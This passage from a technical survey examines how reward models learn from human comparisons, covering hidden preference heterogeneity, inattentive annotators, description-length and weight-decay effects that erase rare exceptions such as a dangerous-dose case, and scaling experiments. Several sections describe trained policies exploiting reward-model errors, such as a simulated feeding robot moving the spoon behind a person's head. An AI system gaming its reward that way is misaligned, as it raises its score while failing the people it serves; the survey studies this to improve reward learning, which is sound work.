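Existing data does not meet these requirements. Aiyer and Shao cite an Arena dataset from January 2024 in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Even this average overstates the number of usable repeats, because the theory requires the same person to judge the same pair on the same task, and Arena's users mostly bring new prompts. Anyone who judged a pair twelve times would remember it, which would violate the assumption that repeats are independent. The theory also assumes that β is known and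 the same for everyone.

Assumptions about the population can replace repeats. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. According to Aiyer and Shao, the paper's alternative relies on symmetry in how users' utilities vary. Symmetry would rule out the example above, because a symmetric population can't pair a small group that cares a lot with a large group that leans slightly the other way. With one anonymous label per person, a developer would struggle to check whether the population is symmetric.

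### Rankings of three outputs

Another way to learn more from each person is to ask for a ranking. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that rankings of three outputs can identify the hidden mix of preferences in a population, which comparisons of two cannot.

Rankings can distinguish populations that anonymous pairwise comparisons cannot. For example, in one population, half of the people rank the outputs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the comparisons look the same. The rankings show that everyone in the first population puts B in the middle, while everyone in the second puts A there. Separate comparisons lose this information because they don't record which judgments came from the same person.

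A developer may want to avoid treating one group much worse than another. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but a rule such as maximizing the product of people's utilities favours the first response. A developer can't apply such a rule with only one comparison per person, because an indifferent population and an evenly divided one produce the same votes.

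According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator can also identify the mix of preferences under mild structural conditions, and so can asking people to pick the best of three outputs. In the example above, nobody in the first population would pick B as best, and nobody in the second would pick A.

These results depend on assumptions about how preferences are structured and how randomly people choose. For example, Chidambaram and colleagues work with rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so judgments about different outputs help estimate the same weights. Without such assumptions, even rankings can be ambiguous. If all six orders of three outputs are equally common, there might be six equal groups with fixed rankings, or everyone might be ranking at random, and only asking the same people again would show which.

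### Differences that annotators don't notice

So far, the annotators have known what they were comparing. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers what happens when they miss something important. Suppose two fluent answers about a medicine differ mainly in that one gives a dangerous dose. Most annotators don't check the dose, so the votes split almost evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes gives the two answers about the same reward.

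Xing adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B).

In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) equal the difference in scores. "Reward" here means the value a person would assign after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how much the reward difference affects the choice, and it can vary between comparisons. The default covers influences unrelated to the reward difference, such as the order of the answers or a liking for a familiar format.

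A reward difference of 4 with attention of 0.02 gives log-odds of 0.08, so answer A wins 52% of the time. A difference of 0.08 with full attention gives the same result. Xing describes both comparisons as hard, the first because the difference is hidden and the second because the answers are close.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative. The number needed to find the better answer is inversely proportional to the square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples it. For the difference of 4 in this example, Xing's lower bound requires at least 507 labels to keep the risk of error below 5%, assuming no default. With full attention, one label would be enough. Although 507 or more labels might establish which answer is better, they wouldn't show that it is much better.

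Asking annotators again or letting them abstain doesn't solve this problem. If no annotator notices the dangerous dose, their repeated answers will vary at random, just as in a population that chooses by chance. If allowed to abstain, many would honestly report no preference. The developer would then conclude that the comparison was noisy or tied, when it needed more time, an expert or a tool that checks doses.

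### The cycle test and a reversed ranking

Uneven attention can show up in the data. If a single set of scores explains people's choices, the log-odds around any closed loop of outputs, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, must add up to zero. This is the logarithmic form of the rule about multiplying odds that Pukdee and colleagues used. The sum stays at zero when people pay equal attention to every pair, because this scales all the score differences by the same factor, but it generally doesn't when attention varies from pair to pair.

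Xing gives an example in which this reverses a ranking. A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and annotators compare each pair equally often. They find B's advantage over C easy to see, but not A's advantages over the other two:

| Pair | Reward difference | Attention | Log-odds | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
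| B against C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no scores can fit them all. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0. As the Borda count theorem implies, B ranks above A because it has a higher average win rate, 64% compared with 60%. B's average is higher because its comparison with C happens to be easy.

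A method that uses the majority preferences would avoid this particular mistake. A beats both of its rivals, so Nash learning would always choose A if it were free to move away from its starting policy. But this works only because every majority is right, and strong defaults could make a majority wrong.

No method can recover the rewards from such votes in general. Xing proves that if both attention and defaults can vary freely between pairs, any set of rewards can explain any set of win rates. Even without defaults, all rewards that agree with the majorities fit equally well, so the table is as consistent with rewards of 100, 1 and 0 as with 2, 1 and 0. Scores can also pass the cycle test and still be wrong. If annotators like concise answers, each output gets a fixed bonus for its brevity, and the log-odds still add up to zero.

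### Cycles in group preferences

The cycle test can also fail when everyone pays full attention. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the outputs A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split for every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

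Nash learning can handle such a cycle. If the policy is free to move away from its starting point, it becomes what Halpern and colleagues call a maximal lottery, which here produces each output a third of the time.

Xing looked for cycles in real votes, starting with 57,477 Arena comparisons between 64 language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest connected group of models. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no single set of scores could represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size. In simulations where a single set of scores did generate the votes, sampling noise alone produced 2.5% on average and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in twenty. The observed 4.2% is therefore unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008).

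The effect is small. The best-fitting scores lose only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and Xing estimates that 0.0013 bits remain after allowing for sampling noise. The evidence also weakens to p = 0.06 when each tie counts as half a win for both sides. Because the votes combine many people and prompts, the cycles could come from group disagreement of the kind described above. The study gives fairly good evidence that no single score per model exactly explains these votes, but it doesn't show that attention is the reason.

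### What response times and gaze add

If the clicks don't contain a distinction, a developer could record more about how people made them. Xing explored this with an existing perception experiment, in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true size of each difference, which is never known for preferences about text.

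A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. A single response time carried more information about the size of the difference, though still only 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Participants also differed greatly in how well they detected the same difference. The effect of a one-step difference on a person's log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If annotators for a preference dataset vary this much and judge different pairs, attention will vary between pairs too, which is the condition that reversed the ranking.

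Looking at one bar for an extra second was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, for a given difference between the bars. That is almost as much as the increase for one step in the true difference. Xing treats this as an example of a default, but cautions that people may also look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

It is unclear how far these results apply to judgments of text. Participants in the experiment knew which feature to examine, and small differences slowed them down. An annotator who doesn't think to check the dose in a medical answer may choose quickly based on style. The fast response would then suggest a clear difference in quality, even though the annotator had missed the most important difference.

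## Calculations: how simplicity removes exceptions

A reward model can miss a preference even when its labels show it clearly and the model is able to represent it. The health chatbot's 10,000 comparisons leave little doubt that people want detailed answers about doses. But this exception needs an extra rule, and training tends to favour models with fewer rules or smaller weights. The model is more likely to learn the exception if the extra rule improves its predictions a lot and adds little complexity.

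### The price of an extra rule

The minimum description length principle measures a model's fit to the labels and its complexity in the same unit, as parts of the length of a coded message. The message contains every label in the dataset. A label that the model predicts with probability p adds −log p to the length, which is also its training loss, so better predictions make the message shorter. The message must also describe the model, and a complicated model takes longer to describe. The best model under this principle is the one with the shortest total length. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

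Without a dose rule, the health chatbot's reward model can learn only that people choose the brief answer 74% of the time overall, and its average loss is 0.573 nats per comparison. With a dose rule, it can predict that people choose the brief answer 80% of the time on ordinary questions and 20% of the time on dose questions. This reduces its average loss by about 0.073 nats per comparison, to 0.500.

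It also adds one number to the model. According to Grünwald (2004), in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, describing one more number costs half the logarithm of the sample size, plus a small constant. This is because n comparisons determine the number only to within about 1/√n. The message has to pick out one of roughly √n distinguishable values, and log √n is half of log n. If we ignore the constant, the dose rule pays for itself when

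0.073 × n > ½ log n,

which is true from about 21 comparisons onwards.

This assumes that the relevant context is already specified. If training has to pick it from 10,000 candidates, such as questions about children or questions typed in capitals, the message must also identify the right one. This adds log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, to the message's length.

| Share of dose questions | Saving per comparison (nats) | Comparisons needed, context known | Comparisons needed, 10,000 candidates |
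|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.073 | 21 | 160 |
| 1% | 0.0082 | 360 | 1,570 |
| 0.1% | 0.00083 | 5,100 | 17,000 |

The totals vary enormously, but the number of dose comparisons they include stays between two and five when the context is known, and at about 16 when the model has to find it. Thousands more comparisons on other subjects would do almost nothing to help the model learn the exception.

The smallest figures are rough. A sample of 21 comparisons contains about two dose questions on average, and one sample in nine contains none. The half-logarithm penalty is also a large-sample approximation. A weaker exception needs more data. If people chose the detailed answer only 60% of the time on dose questions, it would take about 60 comparisons instead of 21.

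By this calculation, the health chatbot has far more data than it needs to justify the dose rule. Over 10,000 comparisons the rule saves 727 nats, and its penalty is only about 14 nats even when the model has to find the context. Rarer exceptions are more likely to be lost. If a type of question appears only about eight times in 82,000 pairs, and people's preference reverses on those questions as it does on doses, a rule for them saves about 6.7 nats. That is just more than the penalty of 5.7 nats when the model is given the context. If the model has to pick the context from 10,000 candidates, the penalty is 14.9 nats, and the rule would need about 18 examples.

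### Networks that switch rules as data grows

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions (simplicity bias), even though nobody trains a reward model by explicitly minimizing the length of a message. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same trade-off predicts which rule a network learns.

In one experiment, small networks learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour matched the answer 75% of the time. Colour is much easier to learn. The networks relied on colour when they had few training images and switched to shape when they had more, as the theory predicts.

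To predict when the switch would happen, the researchers needed to measure how complex each rule was. They couldn't use the number of parameters, because the same network can learn either rule. Instead, they trained networks on increasing numbers of examples of a single rule, and added up how much worse each network predicted the next batch than the fully trained one did. By this measure, a rule that a network learns from a few examples is simple.

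A second experiment made the most accurate rule the most complicated one. The researchers gave 15% of the images the wrong label, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. They also divided the images into two equal groups with opposite colour codes, which made colour useless by itself. Each image carried one of 100 random patterns in its last column of pixels, and the pattern revealed the group. A network that memorized all the patterns could interpret the colour correctly and exceed 85% accuracy. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but used the patterns when trained on more.

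Across many variations of both experiments, the predicted and actual dataset sizes at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. Less reliable colours made the networks stop using colour sooner, and additional patterns delayed the switch to patterns. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

This is good evidence for the trade-off in small image networks trained from scratch. It doesn't show where the bias comes from, because the networks were also regularized by slight weight decay and early stopping. Reward models, by contrast, usually start from a pretrained language model. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex rules simpler to specify by supplying some of their structure in advance. In the health chatbot's case, if pretraining cut the candidate contexts from 10,000 to 10, about 60 comparisons would justify the dose rule's added complexity,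 instead of 160.

### A penalty on large weights

Developers also favour simplicity deliberately, often with a penalty on the squares of the weights. Suppose the reward model has already learned the general preference, a lead of 1.39 for the brief answer, and keeps it fixed. A second weight, w, applies only to dose questions, where the lead becomes 1.39 + w. Matching people's choices would require w = −2.77. With a penalty coefficient of 5, training minimizes

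total loss on the dose comparisons + (5/2) × w².

If people chose the detailed answer in 8 of 10 dose comparisons, the best value of w is −0.86, and the model still predicts that people will choose the brief answer 63% of the time. We can check this because, at the minimum, the predicted number of brief choices must exceed the actual number by 5 times the size of w. The model predicts 6.3 brief choices and people made 2, so the difference is 4.3, which equals 5 × 0.86.

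| Dose comparisons, 80% favouring detail | Weight w | Predicted chance of choosing brief |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.86 | 63% |
| 20 | −1.29 | 52% |
| 50 | −1.85 | 39% |
| 100 | −2.19 | 31% |
| 1,000 | −2.69 | 21% |

The prediction falls below 50% at 24 comparisons. Only the ratio of the coefficient to the number of dose comparisons matters, so a coefficient of 10 would double that threshold. With the 1,000 dose comparisons in the original example, the penalty makes almost no difference.

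More data helps here because the total loss grows while the penalty stays the same. But developers often add the penalty to the average loss, and then the exception's share of the data matters instead of the number of examples. To make the model favour detail on dose questions, that share has to exceed 4.6 times the penalty's coefficient, or 4.6% of the data if the coefficient is 0.01. If dose questions make up only 1%, the model will predict "brief" on them 71% of the time, even with a billion comparisons.

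Using a squared penalty is equivalent to assuming that the effects of contexts follow a bell curve around zero. With a coefficient of 5 on the total loss, that curve has a standard deviation of 0.45. The true effect of a dose question, −2.77, is more than six standard deviations from zero. Such a penalty makes sense if most contexts shift preferences slightly, but it is badly suited to cases where a few contexts reverse them.

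The coefficient of 5 in this calculation doesn't correspond to any particular setting in a real training run. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, has the same effect as a squared penalty under the simplest training algorithm. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that this isn't true for Adam, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight. The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. In the image networks studied in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), weight decay had most of its effect early in training and mattered little near the end.

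### Rare words and rare image classes

The best evidence that weight decay harms rare cases comes from language models and image classifiers. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using different amounts of weight decay. They measured the usual average loss, which counts every occurrence of a token (a word or part of a word), so common tokens dominate it. They also measured a balanced average that gives each distinct token the same weight.

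| Weight decay | Usual average loss | Balanced average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 |

A developer who checked only the usual average could miss most of the damage. This can also happen with the health chatbot. If dose questions make up 1% of the data, a reward model that always prefers the brief answer is right 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for a model that has learned the exception.

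However, the harm to rare tokens was modest at a common weight decay of 0.1, where the balanced loss rose by 6%. Even at 1.0, balanced accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the models mostly became less confident and seldom changed their answers. These figures were measured on training text, so they show underfitting but not whether weight decay helped on new text.

In theory, a penalty can remove a rare token entirely. Pinto and colleagues use an earlier theorem about a simplified network in which the output depends on two layers of weights, both with penalties. If the two penalty coefficients are λ₁ and λ₂, the network learns nothing about a token that appears in N training examples at most about

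λ₁ × λ₂ × N²

times. With 10,000 examples and two coefficients of 0.001, the threshold is 100 appearances.

The single dose weight had no such threshold. Moving one weight slightly away from zero brings a benefit proportional to its size and a penalty proportional to its square, so a small enough weight always brings more benefit than penalty. In the simplified network, two weights are multiplied together, so the benefit and the penalty shrink at the same rate when both weights are small. If the benefit is too low, the best value for both weights is zero. A reward model also has many layers, so an exception might disappear completely in the same way, but the theorem covers a much simpler model.

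Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that regularization chosen for its average benefit can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes. In their most striking case, training on randomly cropped images lowered a network's later accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. This might be because cropping can remove the part of an image that identifies the class, but they also found that weight decay alone reduced accuracy on some classes.

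Even without a penalty, the training algorithm can give rare tokens too little probability. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studies Adam and related algorithms, which divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. A rare token produces a large gradient when it appears, so the algorithm divides the upward correction by a large number. The recent average then shrinks until the token appears again, so the small downward corrections in between are divided by a smaller number. Kar solved a simplified version exactly, with one token appearing at regular intervals. If the interval equals the length of the algorithm's memory of past gradients, the token ends up with 77% of the probability it should have. At five times that length, it ends up with 22%, and lowering the learning rate doesn't help. The bias can be larger when the intervals are random.

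This mechanism probably doesn't carry over directly to a reward model. Training a language model slightly lowers a rare token's probability every time another token appears, but in a reward model, comparisons about other topics don't change a weight that applies only to dose questions.

There is also evidence that weight decay helps rare cases. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) tested image recognition when some classes had very few examples. Giving every class equal weight in the loss raised accuracy only from 46.1% to 47.1%, but adding tuned weight decay brought it to 52.4%. Larger datasets needed less weight decay. According to *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether poor performance on rare classes comes from underfitting or overfitting, though its own analysis favours underfitting.

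The answer may depend on which part of the network we look at. In an experiment on celebrity photographs in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), the network trained without weight decay did worst on the hardest group, about 5 points below the best setting. But after the researchers retrained only its last layer, it did best. It had apparently learned the features it needed without giving them enough weight in the output. If the same is true of a reward model that ignores doses, its developer might be able to restore the exception by retraining the last layer on a better-balanced set of comparisons.

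Reward models rely on simple features, but the evidence doesn't isolate the cause. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), surface features such as verbosity had an average correlation of 0.36 with the preferences of trained models, compared with −0.12 for people's preferences. The paper traces this partly to the training data, where such features often distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that simple features like length tend to lie along a single direction in a reward model's internal representation, and that removing this direction reduces the bias. Biases that depend on context are represented less simply and are harder to remove this way. A reward model may therefore represent a general rule about length more easily than an exception to it, but neither study measured how hard exceptions are to learn.

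### Why simplicity is often right

With few labels, a real exception can look exactly like a coincidence. Suppose 10,000 contexts have no effect on people's preferences, and each appears in 10 comparisons. In every context, people choose the brief answer over the detailed one 80% of the time. On average, the detailed answer will win a majority by chance in about 64 of these contexts, and will win at least 8 out of 10 comparisons in 0.8 of them. So a developer who searched all 10,000 would have a good chance of finding a false exception as convincing as the real one for doses.

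This is why the description-length calculation adds 9.2 nats for picking a context. Eight wins out of ten provide only about 8.3 nats of evidence, slightly less than needed. With 16 wins out of 20, the expected number of false exceptions drops to about one in 7,000, and a model should accept the rule. A developer who already suspects that doses are special can reasonably accept it much sooner, because they didn't have to search for it.

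Even where there is no exception, a flexible model can become far too confident. If ten people each prefer the brief answer 80% of the time, all ten will choose it in 11% of samples. In those samples, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, so without a penalty the gap has no limit. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) shows a related problem in reward models trained on graded ratings, such as "slightly better" and "much better". The scores grew to extreme values without regularization, but stayed stable when the researchers penalized the thresholds between the ratings.

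Large networks can fit noise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes a network trained without regularization on images given random labels from 1,000 classes. The network learned the labels of 95% of the training images, but its accuracy on new images was 0.11%, about what guessing would give. A large reward model could memorize annotators' careless clicks in the same way.

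With the correct labels, the unregularized network classified 99.5% of the training images correctly but only 59.8% of new ones. Weight decay alone raised accuracy on new images to 67.2%. Combining weight decay with altered copies of the training images and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised it to 77.8%, while accuracy on the training images fell to 92.2%.

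More recent work links simplicity to performance on new data more directly. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) derived a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data, based on the length of the description the trained network needs. To estimate that length, they trained networks on growing portions of a dataset, recorded the loss on each new portion before training on it, and subtracted the final network's loss on the same labels. On two image datasets, this estimate correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. That is less surprising than it sounds, because the estimate already includes the network's mistakes on examples it hadn't trained on.

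Simplicity can also keep a model from learning patterns that are real but temporary. In the experiment with 100 random patterns, the networks that used the patterns predicted better as long as the patterns kept their meaning, but they would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns. A preference dataset might contain similar patterns if, for instance, one group of annotators misread the instructions and their prompts shared a recognizable format. A reward model with enough data and capacity could learn their mistake as a preference that applies to prompts in that format.

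### What a single score gains by pooling

Giving each output a single score is another kind of simplicity, and it helps a lot when labels are scarce because it predicts comparisons nobody has made. If A beats B and B beats C, the scores imply that A is likely to beat C. A model that allows any win rate for any pair can represent cycles, in which C beats A, but it can't use the first two comparisons to predict the third.

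*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) works out a toy example with K answers to one prompt and n labels for every pair of answers. It assumes that each answer has a true score and that A's chance of beating B is one half plus A's score minus B's. The example compares a method that estimates each pair's win rate from that pair's n labels with one that estimates each answer's score from all the comparisons that involve it. The upper limit on the error is about √K times as large for the first method as for the second.

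Typical errors behave in the same way as the upper limits here, though that isn't always true. For a closely matched pair, the standard error is 0.5/√n when the model learns each pair separately, and 0.5/√n × √(2/K) when it pools them. With 50 answers (K) and 10 labels per pair (n), the standard error is 16 percentage points without pooling and 3 with it. Formenti and colleagues argue that the larger errors would also give the policy more to exploit during training.

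The example makes the general method look worse than it usually is. In practice, a neural network that reads two answers together can apply what it learns from one pair to similar pairs. The example also favours the single score by assuming that scores fit the true preferences.

Pooling also needs comparisons that link the answers well. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, connectivity fell and the learned scores became less accurate when the losing answers were nearly always very bad or nearly always almost as good as the winners. Choosing losing answers to maximize connectivity helped only when the true scores were far enough apart, and no choice of comparisons compensated for true scores that were too close together.

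Their simulation of preferences that no scores can represent, mentioned earlier, also allows a rough estimate of when a general pairwise model overtakes a single score. It had 16 contexts with 16 possible answers each, which makes 1,920 pairs. The results at smaller sample sizes show how slowly the error fell:

| Comparisons | Average error, scores fit | Average error, no scores fit |
|---|---|---|
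| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

With 2,048 comparisons, a model that learned each pair separately would have about one label per pair, which gives almost no information about a win rate. The single score would be off by 9.2 points on average, and would be a much better choice even though its form is wrong. To match the single score, the pair-by-pair model would need about 33 labels per pair, or roughly 65,000 comparisons in all. With more data than that, the pair-by-pair model would keep improving, while the single score would hardly improve. If scores do fit the preferences, the single score is more accurate at every sample size.

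This comparison averages over all pairs. The pair-by-pair model's errors are random, so they would differ in a new sample of labels. Errors caused by restricting the model to a single score would fall on the same pairs every time, and a policy trained on those scores could learn to exploit them.

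## Experiments on model size and amount of data

According to the calculations above, a reward model learns little about a rare exception from comparisons about other subjects. Most experiments on model size and amount of data can't test this because they report only overall accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. But they do show how much a larger model or dataset improves that accuracy, and so how easily a developer could overlook an exception the model failed to learn.

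### What a doubling buys

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained language models to answer questions using a web browser. They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. Doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Doubling the number of parameters raised it by about 0.4 points, though this trend was noisier. The models ranged from 760 million to 175 billion parameters, which is nearly eight doublings, so going from the smallest to the largest raised accuracy by about 3 points. At these rates, slightly more than tripling the number of comparisons would have given the same improvement.

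A formula from 2022 describes reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters that learned which chatbot replies people found more helpful:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000).

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the comparisons adds 1.0 percentage point and doubling the parameters adds 0.5. The formula isn't universal, because no simple trend fitted similar models trained on comparisons of summaries. Their behaviour changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

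Under both estimates, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 helps as much as increasing it from 16,000 to 32,000, so each added comparison helps most when data is scarce.

*RM-R1* (2025) points to two families of ordinary reward models in which versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed versions with 20 or 27 billion. The paper's own generative reward models, however, gained more from training as their size increased from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters. These gains lay close to a straight line, but three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

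### When more comparisons don't help

The value of extra data also depends on its source. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasing portions of four public preference datasets. When they tested each model on new comparisons from the dataset it was trained on, the larger models gained less from each doubling of the training data. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling.

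They also tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark with categories such as chat, reasoning and safety. For most datasets and categories, more data didn't improve the results, and sometimes it made them worse. SafeRLHF was the best training set for the safety category at every size, and training on 10,000 of its comparisons gave better results than training on 140,000 from a general dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

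More data can also fail to improve a reward model if the labels are careless. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unfiltered comparisons to its training data, and the resulting reward model was no better than the initial one. When it filtered and corrected the comparisons, accuracy kept rising as it added more.

### Larger reward models on simulated robots

A policy trained on an accurate reward model can still fail at its task, and giving the reward model more capacity can make this worse. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied this with simulated robots. Each task had a known true reward, which the researchers used to label pairs of recorded runs. They fitted a small neural network to these labels, trained a policy on the network's scores, and measured how often the policy succeeded at the task.

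| Task | Comparisons | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy's success rate | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a person | 780 | 89% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding a person | 52,326 | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Reaching a target | 780 | 94% | 4% | 83% |
| Reaching a target | 52,326 | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Scratching an itch | 780 | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching an itch | 52,326 | 93% | 1% | 97% |

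The feeding robot failed because its reward model learned to reward moving the spoon forward but did not learn to stop once the spoon had passed the mouth. In nearly all of the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further forward was almost always an improvement. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. The test runs came from the same source as the training runs, so the test accuracy did not reveal the error.

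To study capacity, Tien and colleagues compared a network that had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, with one that had three layers of 256. They measured each network's distance from the true reward on a scale where 0 means that the two rewards are equivalent:

| Where they measured the distance | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| States in the reward model's training data | 0.233 | 0.210 |
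| States the trained policy reached | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger network was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on states like those in the training data, but further from it on the states that the policy learned to reach. A developer who chose between the two networks by test accuracy could easily pick the worse one.

Larger networks helped consistently only in the feeding task with 52,326 comparisons. In the reaching task with the same amount of data, a moderate increase in size improved the policy, but a further increase made it worse than with the smallest network. With 780 comparisons, larger networks generally led to worse policies. These comparisons were all the possible pairs of just 40 runs, so the data was even less varied than one might expect from 780 comparisons.

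In the itch-scratching task, neither more data nor a larger network produced a policy that worked. The right movement depended on several measurements that mattered only in combination, such as the tool's current and previous positions and the force on the skin. The network received these measurements but didn't learn to combine them. The policy improved drastically when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. This suggests that an input that directly marks the relevant context can help more than a larger network.

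These networks were tiny and, unlike most modern reward models, didn't start from a pretrained language model, so the exact sizes at which capacity helped or hurt don't apply to modern ones. The general problem still applies, because training a policy on a reward model moves the policy towards outputs that are rare in the comparisons.

### How data limits optimization

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how much a policy gains from a reward model as the number of comparisons grows. They began with a simplified theory in which the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons, the policy's average gain over its starting point can't exceed

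σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The optimization budget K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The number p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both limits reflect how slowly the best of n random draws improves as n grows. For draws from a bell curve, the best lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average when n is large. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this theory, labels give no information about responses that nobody compared, so the policy can at best pick the top response among those 2pM. The budget has a similar effect, because choosing the best of n random responses takes a budget of at most log n. The policy can gain at most the lower of the two limits.

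To test the theory, the researchers used an existing 70-billion-parameter reward model, in place of human annotators, to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they took up to 8,192 responses, kept the one that the small model scored highest, and scored it with the large model. They repeated this with different numbers of responses and recorded the highest average gain.

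For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than its square root with random errors added to the labels. For the two larger models, the square root of log M predicted the gain significantly better than log M when the labels had no errors. These results are strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

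If the formula continues to hold, going from 300,000 comparisons to 1.2 billion would bring the same improvement as going from 600 to 300,000 did. Doubling the data raises the optimization budget it can support by only 0.7. If a developer exceeds the budget the data supports, the policy may start to exploit the reward model's errors, raising its score while the true reward falls.

Aouad and colleagues use the same p for every prompt, but we can also apply their formula to each topic separately, which they don't discuss. With 82,000 comparisons, a topic with p = 10% supports a budget of about 9.7, whereas one with p = 0.01% supports only about 2.9. A developer who sets one budget to suit the common topic will allow far too much optimization on the rare one. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of comparisons can come within a constant factor of the upper limit, but with 82,000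 comparisons this guarantee applies only if p is at least about 1%. A real reward model can do better than this on rare topics if it generalizes from related ones.

The experiment can't show what happens to minority preferences, because all of its labels came from one artificial judge that gives each response a fixed score. In the version with random errors, about a third of the labels changed, but they were still based on the same scores, so no group of annotators consistently preferred something different. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

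The judge's scores may well contain exceptions that depend on context, but the results are averages over all the test prompts, so they don't show when the smaller models learned these exceptions. The researchers increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts, so part of the benefit of more data may have come from covering more subjects.

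### What average accuracy hides

Suppose the health chatbot's reward model always prefers the brief answer. The table shows how far its average accuracy falls below the best possible 80%, and how much extra data would raise accuracy by the same amount at the rate Nakano and colleagues found.

| Share of dose questions | Accuracy without the exception | Loss | Increase in data worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
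| 10% | 74% | 6 points | 10 times as much |
| 1% | 79.4% | 0.6 points | 26% more |
| 0.1% | 79.94% | 0.06 points | 2% more |

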